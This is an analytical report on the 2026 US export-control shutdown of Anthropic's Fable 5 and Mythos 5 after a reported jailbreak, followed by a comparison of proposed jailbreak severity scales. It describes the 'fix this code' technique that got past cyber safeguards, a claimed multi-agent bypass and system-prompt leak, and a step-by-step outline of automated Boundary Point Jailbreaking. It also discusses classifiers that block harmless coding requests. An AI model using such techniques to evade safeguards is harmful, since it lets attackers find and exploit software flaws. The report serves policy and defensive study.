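Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. In April, Anthropic released an earlier model of this class only to organizations that defend or supply important software, through Project Glasswing, because it considered the risks of wider access significant. On 9 June, it gave Mythos 5 to trusted Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had much stricter cyber safeguards, to the public. The government knew of the release in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says officials did not object. Anthropic makes the stronger claim in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that officials explicitly approved the release.

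Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations for access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the same account, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

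Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy raised it by chance on a call about something else, and that he was also worried about other companies' models. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's different account, in which the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios, but public accounts describe only Amazon's finding in detail.

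On 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the written order, which would mean Anthropic missed it by about three hours. Herrera and Nolan agree with Axios that the deadline came first.

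### How a limit on nationality became a shutdown

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees.

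The Harvard Law Review identifies the document as an "is informed" letter, a fast way for Commerce to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order required only containment, since it would have allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic already blocked access from China, but it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

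Officials seem to have wanted the shutdown. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is accurate, the government used a nationality rule to bring about a shutdown that the rule did not mention.

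Restricting foreigners' access would have been a poor defence against the jailbreak, because an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital's security team would have lost the model.

Lawyers also doubted that the rule applied. The Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a provider "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick relied on powers that Congress and regulators had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

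### The return of the models

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. The official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company made further changes.

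In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. The department had assessed "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product reaches someone who should not have it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick concluded appropriate safeguards were in place.

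He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the same risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts 18 days offline up to 30 June.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's report is not public. The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws who runs the firm Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

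Moussouris explains the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source programs with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". They took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

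*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an attacker could use a request to fix code to locate flaws, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Suppose the model adds a limit on the length of a password field. Anyone who compares the two versions learns that the old one accepts passwords that are too long, and can look for organizations that still run it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris describes only scripts for testing repairs. The two descriptions may overlap, because a script that triggers a flaw to check a repair also shows an attacker how to trigger it. Neither source describes Fable 5 planning or carrying out a complete attack. Kahn points out that the method did not unlock Mythos's best-known ability, which was to find several flaws and link them into an attack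 without human help.

Separately, at about the same time, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by using several AI agents together. He posted what he presented as harmful answers about hacking and chemistry, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied that the examples proved a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. The published accounts of the government's order trace it to Amazon's report, and none gives Pliny's claim as a reason.

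### The dispute over severity

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarises his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to repair the barrier or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

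*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It states that Commerce issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and it describes the jailbreak's severity as disputed. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to work on the safeguard but not to take the model offline in the meantime.

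Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws as few, minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

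Moussouris went further and denied that the behaviour was a bypass. In her view, Fable 5 was fixing a program's flaws, explaining the repairs and writing tests for them, which people who defend software need a model to do. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model.

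The comparison with weaker models is the best published evidence that the finding was minor. However, Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and if Haiku 4.5 could exploit one of them, the task was easy. The comparison therefore does not show whether "fix this code" would also lead Fable 5 to a subtle, unknown flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, which is the outcome officials had most reason to fear. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such ability, but its published account does not describe any test of the technique on harder code.

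The exploit code is also hard to classify as routine defensive work. In its July list of cyber uses, Anthropic classified fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, but developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", a category it intends to block. The demonstration may have been harmless because any model could have written the code, but a safeguard still failed to block a kind of output that Anthropic meant it to stop.

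Officials did not apply the same reasoning to other companies. An administration official told Axios that competing models did not pose a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. This capability threshold helps explain why officials took a jailbreak of Fable 5 more seriously than the same technique used on GPT-5.5, but it does not measure how bad the jailbreak was.

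Critics suspected that the order had a motive other than security. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a contract dispute, and CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Some officials' explanations were as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

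### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Without this margin, a small classifier error would let a dangerous request through. The margin also makes it harder to get a dangerous request through by disguising it slightly. Before the June launch, Anthropic had already made Fable 5's margin wider than that of any earlier model, and users complained that it blocked too much.

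Anthropic distinguishes minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within the margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor.

A wide margin therefore makes this kind of dispute more likely. The more harmless requests a classifier blocks, the more ways there are to get around it without obtaining anything dangerous. An outsider can see that the safeguard failed, but has to examine the output to learn whether the failure matters.

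To fix the problem, Anthropic added a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the figure is based on, and the figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not show how often a reworded version would succeed. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with the official's statement that CAISI had found the first changes inadequate, though both could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but still had a gap.

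When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. For flaws like these, blocking the request may not deny an attacker much. Blocking is more useful if it stops Fable 5 from finding flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It promised to refine the classifier but did not publish how often this happens. The increase is unsurprising, because programmers routinely ask a model to "fix this code". Fable 5 already refused an unusually wide range of harmless requests, and the new classifier in effect widened that range.

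Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic found a way to block the technique, so the first prediction was too pessimistic if the 99% figure is right. The second held up better, as Moussouris was still complaining in July of "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstructed defenders and wasted computing power.

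### What the outage cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That probably indicates how many people could have used it, since the model had been available for less than four days. The documented effects are less precise:

- Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports the remark but describes no interrupted treatment or failed system.
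- Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Axios reports that this weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. On 30 June, partners abroad and some in the United States were still waiting for access.
- Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no firm date for its return. Anthropic promised only to restore it on those services as quickly as possible.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold at the start of July while the company held daily technical discussions with the government about its release.

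None of these accounts gives a figure for lost revenue or work. The losses were probably smaller than they would have been a few months later, because few customers could have come to depend on a model within days and Anthropic's older models still worked.

The order also affected people who had never used Fable 5. Politicians in France and Britain cited it as evidence that their countries relied too heavily on technology that a foreign government could switch off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI with electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

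### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used model. The company wrote that if the government applied the standard behind this recall to the whole industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The argument is sound if the standard is that a model must have no jailbreaks. CNAS considers all models fundamentally vulnerable because they learn the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples and never learn it perfectly. Citing Anthropic's documentation, CNAS reports that before Fable 5's release, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

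But officials described a narrower standard. Their concern was models at or above the level of Mythos, so they left GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models alone. According to Sacks, they had also given Anthropic the option of fixing the jailbreak. A rule that companies must fix a model or withdraw it would let them release models as long as they could fix problems quickly enough.

The time allowed for repair then matters a great deal. Anthropic had 90 minutes for it, and the controls lasted 18 days. If researchers reported one such jailbreak a month and each repair took 18 days, a model would be offline more than half the time. Some of those 18 days were spent negotiating, so an ordinary repair could be much faster. Even so, a company could hardly sell a service on those terms, and the rule would apply to more developers as their models reached Mythos's level.

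The outcome suggests that the government did not ultimately require perfect safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials at first demanded safeguards nobody could bypass. But Commerce lifted the controls even though the new classifier did not block every attempt and Anthropic still said complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

### Acting before the severity is known

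On 12 June, the government had a credible source's report of a jailbreak in a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic's comparisons with other models were only hours old, and the company had an interest in the result. If the jailbreak was serious, waiting could give attackers time for intrusions that nobody could undo, whereas acting on a minor one would deprive users of a three-day-old model for a while. The technique's simplicity added to the urgency, since an attacker could discover "fix this code" by accident.

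This reasoning resembles Microsoft's advice to contain an incident before learning its cause, and xAI's provision for a temporary shutdown until it has a more targeted response. Both leave room for narrower measures. Anthropic might have sent all security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the classifier, or limited Fable 5 to organizations it had already verified. Either measure would have inconvenienced programmers but left the model available for writing, research and other work. The public accounts do not show whether the two sides discussed such options during their calls. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials told Politico the export controls were a last resort after hours of requests, but the requests they described were for a repair or a withdrawal.

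The case for acting first also weakens with time. It justifies a pause of a few days while experts reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other models and find out what it unlocks. The government ran its own tests, so by the third week it should have known far more about the severity. The main reason for keeping Fable 5 offline would then have been that the repair was not yet good enough. Whether that was reasonable depends on test results that the public has not seen.

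CNAS proposes a standing process for such cases. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce a reported jailbreak, rate it on four axes and match the response to the rating. Possible responses would include cutting off public access, repairs and identity checks.

### Harmful use and the missing criterion

Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used Amazon's technique. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had received no report of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. So officials issued the order in response to a demonstrated weakness and the harm they expected from it.

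*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), however, cites an unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak. Nolan, summarizing Albergotti's article, writes that the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but the article describes only access to Mythos.

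The suspicion would help to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to begin with and only approved partners could use it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw it. Concern about who those partners were, or who had access through them, would justify withdrawing it. That concern would also fit the use of export controls and the decision to let Mythos 5 return first, to a list of named organizations. But unauthorized access is a different problem from a jailbreak, and a new classifier on Fable 5 does not solve it.

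Much of the evidence remains private. Besides Amazon's report, the government has not released the results of its own tests or its assessment of diversion risks. Bloomberg published Lutnick's 12 June letter on 16 June, but it contains no finding about the jailbreak. In the published wording of his later decisions, Lutnick refers to "appropriate safeguards" and to the risks "now presented" but does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

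No written severity criterion has emerged for imposing or lifting the controls. A developer that discovers a similar jailbreak cannot tell from the public record whether the government would expect a repair within hours, a restriction on some users or a full shutdown. When Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it acknowledged that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Governments also had no agreed way to decide when to act.

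## July to November 2026: scales for rating the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for rating it. Three organizations proposed ways to rate jailbreaks. On 26 June 2026, CNAS described four axes for judging them. Anthropic published a draft numerical scale at the start of July, and the Frontier Model Forum released a cross-company framework in November.

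Anthropic wanted a scale that would help developers decide which reports to deal with first, launch capable models more safely and describe risks to governments in consistent terms. It took the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Security teams score flaws because there are always more of them, and Resilient Cyber expects that to be true of jailbreaks too. Resilient Cyber cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't address how hard a successful prompt is to find or how much damage it could do, both of which a severity scale has to cover.

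### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) has five levels, numbered from CJS-0, which Anthropic labels informational, up to CJS-4, which it labels critical. The levels in between are low, medium and high. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A rater finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding the scores.

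Capability gain is how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Those tools include scanners that search systems for known flaws, fuzzers that feed a program unexpected input to make it fail, and other widely available AI models. The top score of 4 is for work that matches a human expert's or significantly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert's judgment to pick out the three.

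If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and records CJS-0.

Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. An attacker can use a broad technique against many victims, and it is more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. In the outline that Anthropic published on 30 June, a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. Skill here means skill with language models. Hacking skill falls under capability gain, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other.

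Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) places techniques that a standard red-team effort would find between these two scores.

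Mitchell also reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, the old trick of typing database commands into a web form, rates CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

The sum gives a provisional level. Raters may raise this level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic lists three grounds for raising it and allows for others:

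- One output is severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.
- No repair is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unrepaired findings to create a materially greater risk.

The "fix this code" technique exploited Fable 5's ability to repair programs. The second ground might have applied if Anthropic had not found a way to block the technique.

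Anthropic does not explain whether a rater who has stopped after finding no capability gain may still raise the level. This matters most for the third ground, because two jailbreaks that each add no capability alone could be dangerous together.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate the role of capability gain. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a flaw in Log4j, software that many servers use to record events. An attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

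In Anthropic's example, someone uses a jailbroken model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The attacker has gained something very valuable, so the rater scores capability gain high and moves on to the other three axes.

Suppose somebody uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. It would rate CJS-0 even if thousands of people had copied the prompt from a public forum, because the rater never reaches the discoverability axis.

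The flaw may still be dangerous to anyone who has not updated their server, but an attacker does not need the model to find it. A CJS level is therefore valid only for a particular date. A useful record would include that date and the tools the rater used for comparison, so that others could check later whether the level still held.

The example is also a limited guide to rating real jailbreaks because it concerns one known flaw, whereas a real technique may work on many. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell when asked, the tester still doesn't know whether it would also find a flaw that no scanner detects. To rate the technique fairly, the tester has to try it on harder problems too.

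### CNAS's four axes

CNAS proposed its axes while Fable 5 was still offline. It describes the steps on each axis in words, without numbers:

- **Universality** runs from a jailbreak that works for one prompt, through one that works for many prompts in one field, to one that works across several fields.
- **Depth** runs from a single exchange, through a longer conversation, to a long task that the model carries out by itself.
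- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the resulting material is, from minor or already available abilities to those that could cause severe harm otherwise out of reach.
- **Diffusion** runs from a single sophisticated team, through moderately capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique and finally an openly published prompt.

Depth has no exact counterpart in CJS. Rating depth would have separated the two jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute developed for Fable 5, one for single exchanges and a later one for autonomous tasks. The second is much more useful for breaking into a network, which requires the model to keep complying through dozens of steps. The distinction between the last two steps of diffusion is also helpful, because someone who reads about a technique still has to write a prompt that works, but anyone can copy a published prompt.

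CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to test each reported jailbreak, along with variants of it, on models from across the industry. Raters need these tests to judge what a jailbreak unlocks, because an ability is "already available" only if another model or tool has it.

Testing variants matters because attackers can automate the search for new prompts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that needs only the model's responses. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Randomly distorting their text gets some of them through. The attacker puts attack text in front of the distorted prompts and scores it by the proportion that get through, then reduces the distortion step by step, keeping whatever attack text maintains the score. Eventually the attack text works without any distortion, often on prompts outside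 the original batch.

Even if a team keeps a jailbreak prompt found this way secret, a rival using the same method might soon find another that does the same thing. Rating only the original prompt would then understate how easily attackers can obtain a jailbreak. But the search involves many refused requests, which may get the account banned.

CNAS offers no rule for combining its four axes. Officials would have to decide whether a very dangerous jailbreak known to one team is worse than a milder one that anybody could copy. Leaving this to their judgment avoids false precision but makes it harder to compare cases or predict what officials will do.

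### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum's framework is the first of the three to be proposed by an industry body as a standard for all developers. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, it is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards and to help developers find weaknesses that need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026 and that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

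A rater scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four dimensions. The first two scores make up its severity, and the other two make up its likelihood.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it to others | Without redesign, it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack work, such as finding flaws and writing malware |
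| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can set off an automated attack task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | The attacker needs a large budget for running models, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up and use it |

The rater adds the results for severity and likelihood to reach a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. The maximum works much like the stop in CJS, since a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new cannot be rated high just because it is easy to find. The minimum presumably keeps a jailbreak with a very large capability gain from being rated low because it is narrow or obscure.

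Tom's Hardware gives a denial-of-service attack as an example of a zero. In such an attack, someone floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy these attacks on the black market, so a model that helps with an ordinary one adds little. The score would rise if the model could help build a better attack than the ones for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, and says the developer should handle it through its usual policies and standard cybersecurity ratings.

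As Tom's Hardware describes the capability-gain dimension, a score of 0 depends on how the jailbroken model compares with other tools, whereas a 3 depends on how it compares with the same model without safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak completely removes the safeguards of a model that is no better at hacking than several free ones. The jailbreak fits the description of a 3 because the model now attacks as well as it can, but it also fits a 0 because attackers gain nothing new. The ceiling suggests that the score should be 0, but raters who resolved such cases differently from one another would give the same jailbreak opposite scores.

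### One jailbreak on three scales

Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's framework strikingly similar to CJS, though it could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write it. CNAS's axes overlap with both.

| Feature | CNAS axes | CJS | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Unlocks | Capability gain, up to 4 | Capability gain, 0 to 3 |
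| How widely the technique works | Universality, across all dangerous fields | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Capability scope, within cyberattacks |
| How much the attacker has to do | Partly under depth | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily attackers can get it | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| How the scores combine | No rule | Sum, with a stop at zero capability gain | Sum, with capability gain as floor and ceiling |
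| Room for judgment in the result | Unlimited | May only raise the level | Limited by the floor and ceiling |

Breadth in CJS, scope in the Forum's framework and universality on CNAS's scale measure somewhat different things. A jailbreak that unlocks every kind of hacking but nothing about biology would have the greatest breadth in CJS and a scope of 3 in the Forum's framework, but would reach only the middle step of universality on CNAS's scale. A technique that finds flaws in any program but cannot write malware could score high for breadth in CJS because it works on many targets, but the Forum would give it less than 3 for scope because it covers only one kind of work.

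Anthropic and the Forum also treat beginners differently. Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", and its weaponization axis leaves out hacking skill. A jailbreak that turned thousands of amateurs into competent intruders without helping experts might therefore get only a modest score for capability gain. The Forum gives its top score for ease of deployment when a novice can use the technique. That better suits attacks whose total harm depends on how many people can carry them out.

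To see how the rules work in practice, suppose a research team spends months, and a lot of money on computing, to find a prompt that gets a hosted model to break into one widely used email server. The model exploits a flaw that nobody knew about and that no other tool can find. A beginner could paste in the prompt and the model would do the rest, performing as well as it would without safeguards. The prompt doesn't work on any other target, and the team has told only the developer about it.

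This jailbreak scores at the top of CNAS's axes for depth and unlocks, and at the bottom for universality and diffusion. CNAS's scale has no total score.

Under CJS, the jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, high for ease of weaponization, and zero for both breadth and discoverability. With half the axes at zero, the sum alone would understate the danger of an unknown flaw in software that thousands of companies run. Anthropic's first ground for raising a level fits this case almost exactly, and a rater could use it to raise the rating as high as CJS-4.

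In the Forum's framework, the scores are 3 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 3 for deployment and 0 for discovery, for a total of 6 out of 12. The floor might then raise the final rating.

If somebody posts the prompt online, the discovery score rises to 3 and the total to 9. CJS discoverability also rises to its maximum, and diffusion to its last step. If the maker of the email server later repairs the flaw and scanners begin to detect it, the capability gain disappears and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even if the AI developer has done nothing. Repairing the software can therefore be as effective as repairing the model when a jailbreak depends on one flaw, but it would not help much against a jailbreak that lets people find new flaws every day.

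### Agreement between raters

A common scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same rating. Anthropic's draft reports no trial in which independent raters did so, but the dispute over Amazon's finding suggests how widely their ratings could differ.

A rater who accepted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would score the capability gain at zero and stop at CJS-0. Another might suspect that "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to find subtle flaws that only a model of its class could find, and score the gain at 3 or 4. Both could agree that the request was simple to use, which would raise the second rater's total further. Their ratings would differ by several levels because of one disagreement that a test could settle. CNAS's proposal to test jailbreaks across the industry would help more here than a more precise description of each score.

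The rule for discoverability is also ambiguous in this case. Amazon's researchers had reported the technique in confidence, which suggests a score of zero. But any programmer might discover it by accident when typing "fix this code", and Anthropic gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. The full score makes more sense, because an attacker could find the same words even if the researchers kept them private.

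Other organizations have replaced some of these judgments with measurements. FAR.AI, for example, measures the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak succeeds and the cost of finding it by automated search (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A rater could use the share to score breadth and the cost to score ease of discovery. The cost depends on the searcher's tools, so it would need regular revision.

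0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* goes further and calculates the whole score from a formula. It combines the share of AI companies affected, the share of models affected, the share of subjects to which an attacker can redirect the technique, and the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%:

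10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

Two people with the same test results would get the same score from 0DIN's formula, which makes it more consistent than CJS. However, it measures how thoroughly a technique defeats safeguards and leaves out how much capability attackers gain from it. A jailbreak that made every company's model recite a hacking tutorial could score close to 10, whereas CJS would rate it zero.

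### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what attackers could already do, and that baseline changes quickly. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in February 2026 that an ability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had described the choice of baseline as an open question on which companies might benefit from a common approach. CJS and the Jailbreak Rating Framework both use whatever tools exist at the time of the rating as the baseline.

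Anthropic's reason is that refusing to do what other models already do hurts defenders more than attackers. It applies the same reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic counts finding easier flaws as low-risk. If it keeps to this rule, its classifiers should gradually block less as other companies' models improve.

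The baseline may rise within months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found openly released models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short cyber tasks. The gap was about seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but the institute considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer scenarios to test.

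A jailbreak's rating could therefore fall from a high level to CJS-0 in less than a year without any repair. This estimate is rough, because an open model can match a closed one on average and still lack the particular ability that a jailbreak unlocks. But if the rating falls for this reason, attackers can get the same help from an open model that nobody supervises. The developer can correctly conclude from the lower rating that a repair would prevent less misuse, but a government would be wrong to conclude that the danger has fallen.

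A moving baseline also raises the question of whether another company's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was much cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5. Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 unlocks a task that a jailbroken Grok can also do. If the jailbroken Grok counts, the capability gain is zero, and one company's poor safeguards have lowered the severity rating of another company's failure. If every company reasoned this way, none would have much reason to fix its model first. If the jailbroken Grok doesn't count, the rating exaggerates what the attacker gains, because they could easily switch models.

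Anthropic includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" among attackers' existing tools, but this does not clearly settle whether a rival's model counts if it has to be jailbroken first. A reasonable compromise would be to count the model only if attackers could jailbreak it easily and reliably, and to record that the rating depends on this. The developer with the weaker safeguards would then have a visible reason to improve them.

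A fixed baseline, such as the online resources of 2023 used in Anthropic's earlier policy on biological and chemical weapons, would avoid some of these problems. Ratings would remain comparable from year to year, so they would show a steady rise in danger. But they would become less useful for deciding what to fix. A model that found Log4Shell today would still look alarming by the standard of December 2021, and a developer might spend weeks stopping it from doing what scanners already do.

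### Adding scores on an exponential scale

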